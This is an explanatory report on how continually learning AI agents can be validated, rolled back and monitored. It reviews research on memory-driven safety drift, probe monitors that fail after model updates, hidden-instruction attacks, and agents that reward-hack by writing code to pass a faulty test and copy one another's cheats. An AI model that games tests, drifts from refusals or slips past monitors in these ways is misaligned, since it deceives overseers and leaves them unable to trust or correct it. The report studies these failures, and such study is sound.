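The improvement test is a careful version of the usual practice of keeping whatever works better. It accepts an update only when the evidence shows that power is higher than in the current version, and it limits the mistakes allowed over its lifetime. It still did no better than no validation for drugs, and did much worse than no validation for features. The version with the 81.7% rate checked the results every day and launched a feature if any of three measures, or any of three groups of users, looked good enough. Each of these changes raises both power and false positives because it gives the agent more chances to approve a feature. The test correctly detected the increase in power but did not measure false positives.

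Continual validation reduced statistical power. With drugs, the final agents recognised 55% of the products that really were equivalent, while the ideal reviewer recognised 67%. A developer could still get a change approved after a rejection. In one run, validation rejected a proposal to check a feature's results every day, which had a 17% bound on false positives. The developer then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and that rule passed.

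The stored benchmark did slightly better than continual validation on the features because its scenarios exposed every seriously harmful update. With drugs, its scenarios missed some. Continual validation has a similar weakness, since its guarantee covers only the scenarios it simulates. Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that behaved well only at the numbers of volunteers in the fixed scenarios. All four passed, though false positives reached 9.8% at other numbers. All four failed when the validator drew scenarios at random after each freeze, but the guarantee still depends on the range from which it draws.

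The purchasing agent would be harder to validate. Its memory grows with each decision, and each addition counts as a new version, so it would have to save up its notes and submit them in batches. Showing that an agent with a 2% error rate is below a 3% limit takes between 4,000 and 5,000 test invoices at the strictness required for a first update. Testing each of the 900 notes as a separate update would take around ten million invoices in total. Weekly batches would reduce that to roughly 300,000.

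Somebody also has to generate invoices with known right answers, and testing on them costs money. Running the complete drug agent on the 500,000 datasets of a single scenario would have cost about $750,000. The researchers avoided this cost by running only the code that computes the agent's decisions. They could do this because the agent's language model could only run that code or pass the study to a human. The purchasing agent's model interprets the notes itself, so the company couldn't leave it out of the tests.

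### Which version to compare with

Suppose that 2% of the purchasing agent's decisions were wrong in January. The finance department could accept each new version if its error rate is at most half a percentage point higher than the last version's, or at most half a point higher than January's. Or it could set a fixed limit of 3%. The table shows the error rate that each rule would allow, assuming perfect tests.

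| Rule | After ten notes, each half a point worse | After the agent has improved to 0.5% | After invoices get harder and January's agent would be wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 7% | 1%, then 1.5%, and so on | Half a point above the current rate, then more |
| January's version | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Fixed standard | 3% | 3% | 3%, if any agent can achieve it |

The last-version rule catches sudden failures and doesn't require the company to keep an old agent in working order. But, like a monitor with a moving baseline, it doesn't limit how much worse the agent can get over many updates. The other two rules set a limit but let the agent lose all its gains since January. Comparing with every approved version, as BAC does, prevents that. Once the company has approved an agent with a 0.5% error rate, it can't accept a later one with a rate above 1%. A company could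 combine this comparison with the fixed standard, which works even if all the earlier versions were poor.

Comparison with the original can allow for changes that the world has made necessary, if the department runs this month's invoices through both versions. If the courier switches to a single monthly bill, January's agent gets that bill wrong, and the note that corrects the error passes easily. The common objection that comparison blocks necessary changes does apply to a rule that requires January's answers, or that tests the agent on January's invoices.

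That reply works less well when the world changes a lot. In the last column, January's agent has become such a low standard that it gives the company little protection. Statistical guarantees also weaken. Feng and colleagues simulated a world in which the ranking of versions kept changing, so that bad updates looked good at times. Sensitivity under BAC ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the program that never changed. They recommend using BAC and BABR only where the ranking is reasonably stable.

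A fixed standard doesn't slip this way, but it may become impossible to meet. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) deals with this by letting a medical program abstain for a fixed penalty. As long as the patient population changes only a limited amount at each step, the program's average loss never exceeds the penalty for abstaining plus a small margin. In simulations, the method learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

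For the purchasing agent, abstaining means sending the invoice to the clerk. Sun and colleagues prove that a change which only turns a yes into a referral to a human can never raise the false-positive rate, so it needs no new validation. If someone leaves the agent a note to ask about the courier's bills, it could therefore take effect immediately, but a note to approve them would have to wait for a test. The clerk gets more work in the meantime. If the 3% standard itself no longer makes sense, the finance manager can change it, and that decision can then be traced to a person and a date.

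### The sorites paradox

Philosophers have long discussed a similar puzzle called the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grains one after another eventually does. Nobody can say which grain made the difference, because "heap" has no sharp limit.

The company does have a sharp limit. Under its 3% standard, an agent with an error rate of 2.9% is acceptable and one with a rate of 3.1% is not. Some particular note therefore pushes the rate above 3%, and reviewers could find that note by checking the total.

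Measurement brings back some of the vagueness. A simulation can show that an error rate is below a limit by some margin, but never that it is exactly at the limit. In the drug experiment, continual validation rejected 19 updates whose true rates were too close to 4.52% for the researchers to classify. More data would settle most such cases, but counting grains can't settle where a heap ends.

Some limits on an adapting system are vague, like the heap. The clerk doesn't stop understanding the file at any particular note. The company can still decide to review the whole file after every 100 notes. The number is arbitrary, and 90 would work just as well, but a review at a fixed number is more likely to happen than one that waits until there are too many notes.

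## Why changes are hard to interpret and to undo

A clerk who reviews the notes file will find the February note about the courier and can see from it what changed. The clerk can't tell from the note alone what effect it has, because that depends on which invoices arrive and on hundreds of other notes. The file also doesn't show that the agent wrote the note because of a correction from the clerk.

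A clerk needs all three pieces of knowledge to correct the agent. Without knowing the note's effect, the clerk can't tell whether it is worth removing. The clerk also can't stop the agent from writing the note again without knowing why the agent wrote it.

### Reading instructions, memories and weights

Instructions are the easiest layer to inspect. If someone changes the purchasing agent's standing instruction from "ask about unusual invoices" to "ask about very unusual invoices", any text comparison tool will highlight the added word. Finding out how many fewer questions the agent then asks still requires testing the agent.

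Memories are readable too, though there may be a lot to read. Three agents in a research project made 707 edits to their text files in 22 days, or about 32 a day, according to Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026). The bigger difficulty is that a memory's text doesn't show its influence, since the agent may retrieve a note and ignore it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a test in which a model got 36 of 306 questions about long conversations wrong, even though it always had the right evidence in front of it. AI judges from two model families both attributed 16 of these errors to the model losing track of a fact that had changed. Judges could agree on whether such an error had occurred, but hardly ever on its mechanism, such as whether the model had used a more prominent value instead of the right one or had never applied a revision.

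A weight update can adjust billions of numbers, and it is noticeable mainly through the system's behaviour, as with Composer's clarifying questions.

### How layers interact

Suppose the purchasing agent's instruction to ask about unusual invoices never changes. In January, a second invoice from the same supplier on one day is unusual, so the agent asks about it. By September, the agent's notes describe so many exceptions that hardly anything counts as unusual. If the clerk compares the January and September instructions, they will be identical, even though the agent now applies them differently.

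Changes to the weights can have the same effect more directly. As Tallam puts it, editing the self-description alters the instruction, while changing the weights alters "the interpreter of the instruction". Instructions can also influence later changes to the weights, because an agent told to be quick may notice and record different things from one told to be careful, and developers may then train it on those records.

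An agent's weights, memory and tools are connected, which makes it hard to remove information from one layer at a time. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes "backflow", in which the model regenerates from its weights information that someone deleted from the agent's memory. An agent with a search tool can also look the information up again, so *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) defines successful removal as covering weights, memory and tools together.

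### A rollback experiment

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description also restores its original behaviour, using an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. In a training phase, the agent with the edited description repeatedly met users who asked for speed and confidence, and it chose which exchanges to store.

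Tallam then compared four conditions on five tasks in which a hasty answer could do damage:

- rolling out a security patch with incomplete data
- handling a suspicious payment
- advising on a possible data breach
- approving a contract with a vague clause
- releasing a barely tested software fix

A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages. "Decisive style" measures how strongly the answers reflect the edited description.

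| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | From the training phase | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Original | From the training phase | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Editing the description and adding memory raised the decisive-style score by 7.0 − 2.0 = 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the original description, the score was still 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 points above the control. The share of the change that survived is therefore

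3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

Tallam calls this share the hysteresis ratio. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as its present settings. The ratio would be 0 if behaviour had fully recovered and 1 if restoring the description had had no effect. It varies by measure; for thoroughness, it is 3.0 / 3.2, or 0.94.

The last column of the table shows why a partial restoration can be worse than it looks. In the restored condition, the agent had instructions to be careful but also memories of users who disliked caution. The memories often had more influence, so the agent's behaviour fitted its instructions poorly. An overseer who checked only the self-description would have found the original text and seen no drift.

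The experiment used only one family of models and five tasks, all written by Tallam, and its judge came from the same family as the agent. It also lacked a control agent that met the same users with its original description. One of those users asked the agent to remember that speed matters more to the team than completeness. A careful agent might well have stored that request and become more decisive too. In that case, the 5.4 would reflect what users wanted, and the edit would have had little lasting effect.

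A later pilot by Tallam used two models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the judge with direct measures of how far the answers differed from the control's. This time the memory held 50 general technical questions and answers. On a measure of difference in meaning, GPT-4o mini's answers were 0.149 from the control's after the description was restored, compared with 0.153 after the edit alone. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.145 and 0.130. Both models therefore stayed about as far from their original behaviour as they had been after the edit. But these measures don't show how the answers changed, only by how much, and adding 50 items to the text a model reads might change its answers whatever the items are about. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't show that memory is the cause. A planned study of 2,700 answers is meant to distinguish between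 the explanations, partly by adding meaningless filler of the same length.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), agents that started out identical gave different answers to a personality questionnaire after interacting with others. The shift remained when the researchers turned off the module that extracts structured memories and kept only verbatim excerpts of the conversations. They suggest that structured memory may instead have steadied the agents. The evidence is weak because each condition had only three runs, and the agents still had a form of memory in the excerpts.

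*CrystalMem* (2026) measured how much capability agents regained after their memory space was cut to a quarter and then restored. Agents using four existing memory methods recovered only 71% to 89% of their earlier capability, presumably because extra space doesn't bring back discarded entries. Those using the paper's own method recovered 98%, so losses of this kind depend heavily on how developers design the memory.

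### What a deletion leaves behind

Tallam left the memories in place, and an overseer could try deleting them as well. But if the clerk deletes the February note in September, the agent still has records of all the same-day courier invoices it paid without comparing invoice numbers. Nearly all those payments were correct, so the agent may infer the same rule again when it next looks for lessons in its records.

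A faulty rule can shape what an agent does, and the agent may then use its record of that behavior to write a new rule with the same fault. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They found associations between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this account but don't prove it. They also built an agent that keeps its records but writes new guidance for each task and discards that guidance afterward. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, so an agent can benefit from experience without keeping its rules, though its records can still pass on an error.

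Copies also make changes hard to undo. In a test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting a user's original message leaves such memories in place. One version of mem0, a memory system for agents, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. According to *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a user profile can also keep a claim after someone removes the conversation that supported it.

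Even without copies, an agent may be able to work out what someone has deleted. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations. One message disclosed each secret, and other messages supported it without stating it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse. In a system that stored every message word for word, deleting the disclosure cut the share of secrets the assistant could report from over 90% to under 60%. But when the researchers gave the model all the surviving evidence directly, it recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets across the systems they tested. It still recovered 39% to 76% after they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, although deleting at most five of the right supporting messages would have been enough to prevent recovery.

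The percentages show that an agent can appear to have forgotten something because its search fails to find the evidence. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues planted these clues on purpose. Likewise, the purchasing agent may still have the old rule even if it handles one test invoice correctly after the clerk deletes a note.

### Why delay makes correction harder

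In March, the clerk could have corrected the agent by rewording one note. By September, the clerk would also have to find every later note based on it. The finance manager could instead restore the whole file from February, but the agent would lose seven months of useful lessons about other suppliers.

Tallam calls this a ratchet because each time a change spreads to another layer, restoring the first layer becomes less effective. Delay is therefore itself a risk, and Tallam argues that overseers should review an agent as often as changes occur in its deepest adapting layer. The purchasing agent writes notes every day, so a monthly check of its instructions would be too infrequent.

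*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) states that whether recovery is possible depends on what an agent does between the start of its drift and the attempt to repair it. It defines a change as irreversible if no operation available to the agent at that time can restore the earlier state. A duplicate payment to a courier may be easy to recover in April but impossible to recover by September if the courier has since gone bankrupt.

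### Interpreting weights that keep changing

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. They often use probes, small classifiers that read the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe might flag a harmful request before the model answers it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests using such methods to check whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive each update. If 50 internal features implement refusal, overseers could check those 50 instead of testing the model with many prompts. The initiative adds that mature methods for this don't yet exist.

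Changes are hard to interpret partly because a probe stays the same while the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested fixed probes on two models under 12 kinds of update. Storing the weights less precisely to save space hardly affected the probes, but further training made them worse. The damage also varies between models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), training a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests lowered its probes' scores by 8 to 10 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Scores for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family fell by about one point or less.

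A probe also needs a score threshold for raising an alarm. If an update raises all the probe's scores, it may still rank requests correctly but start flagging harmless ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that safety training disrupted probes' alarm thresholds more than the same amount of general training, so an update intended to make a model safer can make its safety monitor less reliable.

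Probes are sometimes easy to repair. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, but that the information they had been reading was still in the model. If *h* is an activation in the new model, a matrix *A* and a vector *b* can translate it back into the old model's terms:

*h*(old) ≈ *A* *h*(new) + *b*

Fitting *A* and *b* takes activations from both models but no new labelled examples. This translation restored the probes in all nine cases. It requires a copy of the old model, and someone has to repeat it as the weights change. It also restores only the probe's ability to read what the model stores, which may be the wrong information.

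A probe isn't enough to understand a mechanism, so many researchers decompose a model's activations into a dictionary of features that people can name. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a model that links images and text made the original dictionary useless and erased about 80% of its concepts. But *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) found that a Gemma model trained repeatedly on its own output changed a lot internally, without an equally large or lasting decline in how interpretable its features were.

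A model may keep a capability while the mechanism behind it changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work in which a model kept the same algorithm during training, but different components took over carrying it out. An explanation that researchers have confirmed for one version of a model may therefore not apply to another. This complicates the proposed check on the 50 refusal features. If some of them disappear, the model may have lost its ability to refuse, or it may now refuse through a different mechanism.

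Researchers have had more success comparing a model before and after training, which they call model diffing. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their method on ten models trained to have a particular quirk, such as believing false facts. The method found internal directions that caused the new behaviour, and the researchers could use these directions to reduce it. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next words, which can reveal what the training was about even when the text is unrelated to it.

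*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores another approach, describing the internal differences in plain language. Dingeto audited a published tool of this kind, which rates each description by how well a second network can reconstruct the activation from it. Only about 2% of the specific claims in the descriptions detectably affected that score. The true share may be higher, but a good score is still poor evidence that any particular claim is correct.

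Model diffing suits a system that changes in occasional, narrow steps. A model that learns from thousands of users would change in many small, unrelated ways at once, and overseers would need to save versions often enough to separate those changes.

Those saved versions also make weights easier to restore than Tallam's ranking of the layers might suggest, because loading an old copy brings back the old model exactly. Removing one bad learned behavior while keeping the good ones is harder.

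Developers can also design for reversal. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *In-Cell Learning* for compressed models, which store each weight as a rounded value. During training, they keep each weight within the range that rounds to its stored value, so rounding the weights again gives exactly the released file. The update is a separate file that an operator can subtract. However, each update leaves less room for further changes, and restoring that room means issuing a new version of the released file. They also don't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) likewise reports exact rollback in a design that keeps learned behaviour separate from the original model.

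### Tracing harm to its cause

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a large duplicate invoice in September and the company asks an investigator to find out why. The cause might be the model's original training, something the agent learned later, the clerk's correction or a combination of these. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continual learning makes such questions harder to answer, while liability rules assume that someone can identify a decision.

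The investigator needs the agent's exact state when it paid, which means the version of the model, the instructions, the notes file and the notes it retrieved for that invoice. An agent's written reasoning might help too, but in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The most direct evidence comes from replaying the invoice with one thing changed at a time. Because a model's answers vary, each version needs many runs. The results might look like this:

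| Version replayed | Duplicate paid, out of 50 runs |
|---|---|
| January's agent | 1 |
| September's agent | 47 |
| September's agent without the February note | 46 |
| September's agent without the February note or any notes based on it | 2 |

January's result shows that the original agent would rarely have made this payment. The third row seems to rule out the February note as the cause, but only because later notes repeat its mistake. To run the fourth test, the investigator has to know which earlier notes each note was based on. Wang and colleagues record this by listing the rules shown to an agent each time it acts. They caution that such a list shows what the agent was exposed to, not what influenced it, so the replays are still necessary.

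The tests are simpler when only one layer can change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studied agents whose weights stayed fixed, so the researchers could attribute any drift to memory. If the weights, instructions and notes had all changed since January, the investigator would have eight combinations of old and new layers to test. Some might be impossible to run if the supplier no longer had January's model. The duplicate might also go through only when the new weights and the new notes are both present, in which case neither alone is the cause.

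Finding the cause doesn't settle who is responsible. Every replay might lead back to the clerk's correction in February, but the clerk told the agent only that this courier bills each delivery separately. An investigator with a record of the clerk's words can compare them with the note and see that the agent made the rule too broad. The investigator would then look to the supplier and the finance manager rather than the clerk.

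If an agent keeps only its own note of what a clerk told it, the clerk may get the blame for a mistake the agent made. *Always-On Agents* (2026) therefore describes provenance as a record of an item's source, its time and every transformation since. It compares losing provenance to remembering a fact but forgetting where you learned it. Most agents lose provenance by default, though software can be built to keep it.

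## What experiments on adaptive AI agents show

Most experiments on adapting agents compare an agent's responses to the same harmful requests before and after it has learned for a while. Researchers often measure the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests the agent declines, or the attack success rate, which is the share it carries out. Some studies also use the attack success rate for attacks that hide instructions in a web page.

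### Four ways to become less safe

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on four kinds of change: to a model's weights and to an agent's memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to produce an answer).

The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and saved strategies from them as memories. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests was 99.4% before this practice and 54.4% when it was given the strategies, while its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals.

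Changing the weights had a similar effect. Every model tested became less safe after training on problems it had generated itself. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped avoiding phishing sites. Its rate of completing unsafe tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%, according to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

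The workflow experiment is the most awkward for overseers because the final workflow looks harmless, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. An optimiser spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming problems, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three answers independently and combined them into one. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request may also be the most dangerous.

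The tool results are weaker evidence about the effects of adaptation. Eight models each attempted 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, the agent could write a tool, such as a script for unpacking archives. In the second, it could reuse the tool where careless code was dangerous, such as on an archive containing a malicious file path. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. That figure doesn't separate the effect of keeping a tool from that of ordinary careless coding, which an agent that doesn't adapt can also produce.

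### Harmless memories

Software repair is harmless, so the coding agent had not learned its new willingness from bad examples. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* examined this effect in seven models. In a simulated household, agents gathered experience from 269 harmless chores, and the researchers tested them on 269 hazardous instructions every 20 steps as they accumulated memories. Other agents learned from harmless web tasks and then faced harmful ones. Attack success rose for all seven models.

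The researchers replaced the memories with longer general instructions, about the same length as the memories, to rule out the effect of extra text alone. Tallam's pilot could not rule this out. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the five models compared.

| Model | Web: before | Web: memories | Web: longer instructions | Household: before | Household: memories | Household: longer instructions |
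|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Longer instructions alone had little effect. This comparison is imperfect because the longer instructions also added clarifications and constraints, which might make an agent more careful. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used a better control, a memory with neutral content, and still found that in every model tested, biased memories shifted the settings that agents chose when calling tools.

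Annotators read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories responsible described how to get a task done, and none described when to stop, so they pushed the agent towards acting. Retrieving more of these memories at once made the agents even less safe.

In 18% to 39% of the household cases, however, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly. Without the memory, the agent had been safe only because its output didn't work. This may also explain why Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the table, looks safest in the household before it has any memories. Part of the measured loss of safety therefore comes from the agent becoming more competent rather than less cautious, though this makes it no less dangerous to the people exposed to it.

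When the agent's memory also included 50 harmful tasks it had refused, attack success rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) measured how adaptation affected both task completion and safety in the same agents. They gave a simulated personal assistant access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records, and let it rewrite its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. They compared each adapting agent with an otherwise identical agent that could not adapt. Across 720 tests with three models, the adapting agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the non-adapting agents. The adapting agents also broke a safety rule in 316 tests, while the non-adapting agents broke none.

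The twin's zero failures partly reflects how the tasks were chosen, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the twin handled safely and the adapting agent did not. Across all 3,435 attempts in that search, the adapting agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). The search was also designed to provoke failures. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that useful updates can cause unsafe behaviour, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

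### Newer models, same traps

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Several of the researchers also worked on *Your Agent May Misevolve*, so this is more an update than an independent check.

The memory test has 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gives the agent a record of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request where copying what worked before would be wrong. A customer-service record might show that refunds earned high ratings, which could lead the agent to refund a customer who hasn't asked for a refund. With such records, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service, from 40% to 100% in sales and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. Nine other models also got worse, while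 Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% throughout.

Because the researchers designed the records, the test shows that an agent's own history can mislead it, but does not measure how often a real history would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score but is not immune to the effects of memory, since its attack success rate in the web test above rose from 17% to 22%. It also reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of 25 cases, and the rates for all the models ranged from 24% to 56%.

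The models did even worse with other people's code, adopting software that contained hidden malicious code in 82% to 95% of 371 cases. A reminder to treat such code as potentially unsafe cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 86% to 3% but did not change its unsafe reuse of its own tools. The same kind of reminder barely changed how two other models handled outside code. An instruction that works for one model and one kind of change therefore may not work for others.

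### One cheat in a shared record

Agents that work in teams can also pick up behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. An honest agent could submit its correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

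When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the record, because teams that already contained a cheater may have had problems on which cheating was easier or more tempting. Vaid made a cleaner comparison by planting the cheats. With no cheat in the record, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and adding one accepted cheat raised that share to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. The 44% is high for a record without a cheat in it. Another experiment may explain this, since merely telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted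 led 30 of 68 to cheat.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. In one experiment with unlabelled submissions, 61 of the 80 agents exposed to a single cheater cheated too. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

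Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. About a third of the agents worked on a second problem, and none of them cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. The effect appeared in GPT-5.6 Luna, which about four-fifths of all the agents ran on, in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

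Whether this is runtime adaptation depends on where one looks for the lasting change. The agents' weights were fixed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, at 70% compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so individual agents carried almost nothing forward. The record persists, and every agent opens it in the next round. A team can therefore adapt even though none of its members does, and an auditor who tested each agent separately would find the 7% that cheat when working alone.

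### Adaptation that helped or did no harm

The best evidence that memory helps comes from Tablan and colleagues, whose agent learned from feedback on simulated banking tasks. They report that corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. The open model Mistral Large also improved with its own notes, but it improved more, from 6.4% to 28.9%, when it read the notes that Claude Sonnet 5 had written.

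After learning, the agent could still do most of what it could do before. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large could solve without memory, it still solved 11 after learning from success and failure alone and 10 after learning from corrections. The researchers did not test whether the agent became more willing to do something harmful, so these gains are compatible with the losses in the other studies, just as the *SEABench* agents improved and deteriorated at the same time.

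In one experiment, agents that changed themselves became harder to attack. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents were built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and could edit the file that held their core instructions. The researchers then ran 30 hidden-instruction attacks on four models, first with the original file and then with a version that one of the agents had rewritten. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one for each of the other two models.

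All four results come from the same rewritten file, so they are four measurements of one self-modification. Moltbook was also an unusual place to learn. Of its 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness, so the agents had spent two days reading something like security advice. Even so, the result shows that self-modification does not always make an agent less safe. Together with the effect of refusal memories, it suggests that whether an agent becomes more or less safe depends largely on what it learns from.

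Other work allows adaptation but limits it. *SAHOO* (2026) measures how far a self-improving system has drifted from its goals and enforces constraints as it changes. It reports consistent quality gains on three types of task while its measures of alignment stayed stable. These results are evidence about adaptation under supervision. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* describes it as an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes without any human input.

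### Sudden, early and gradual declines

If governability is lost gradually, safety might also decline slowly and steadily, and one experiment found roughly that. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on self-generated problems for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The models' safety trended downwards during training.

Attack success against agents with memory, by contrast, rose sharply in the first stages of the household tests and then stayed at the higher level. An early rise can be worse for an overseer than a slow one. If the finance department took its baseline after the purchasing agent's first week, the baseline would already include most of the decline in safety, and the agent would look stable in later comparisons.

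In the longest run in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its attack success rate on 657 test cases rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The researchers describe this as a gradual, compounding decline in safety, but it can be hard to tell from a plateau. The rise amounts to about 20 more successful attacks in a single run, so it is weak evidence that safety keeps eroding for as long as an agent keeps learning.

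Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of service by a customer-service agent and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds lead to high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the drop in safety well, but the logs make the explanation credible.

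A change can also cause a failure much later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permissions, mostly to make them more efficient. One shortcut was to remember that a permission was valid and check it again only if its version number changed. Programs with such shortcuts passed every test. After four rounds of rewriting, the researchers introduced a rule that let somebody revoke a permission without changing its version number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 were now unsafe, while the original programs remained correct. The purchasing agent's note about the courier is a dormant fault of the same kind.

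These results fit the claim that changes too small to trigger a review can have large effects. They count against the broader claim that safety always declines gradually. One generous refund is an ordinary event, and remembering a valid permission is an ordinary optimisation. A statistical monitor with an early enough baseline could catch a sudden jump in unsafe behaviour, but it would have missed the shortcut in the permission checker until the rule changed.

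### Measuring governability

Nearly all these results describe what an agent did, not whether anybody could have noticed, judged or reversed the change. On Moltbook, the OpenClaw agents became harder to attack, and a safety test would measure only that improvement. But the agents stored what they had learned in six different forms, including log files, skill files and changes to program code, which Liu and colleagues warn makes them harder to monitor and audit.

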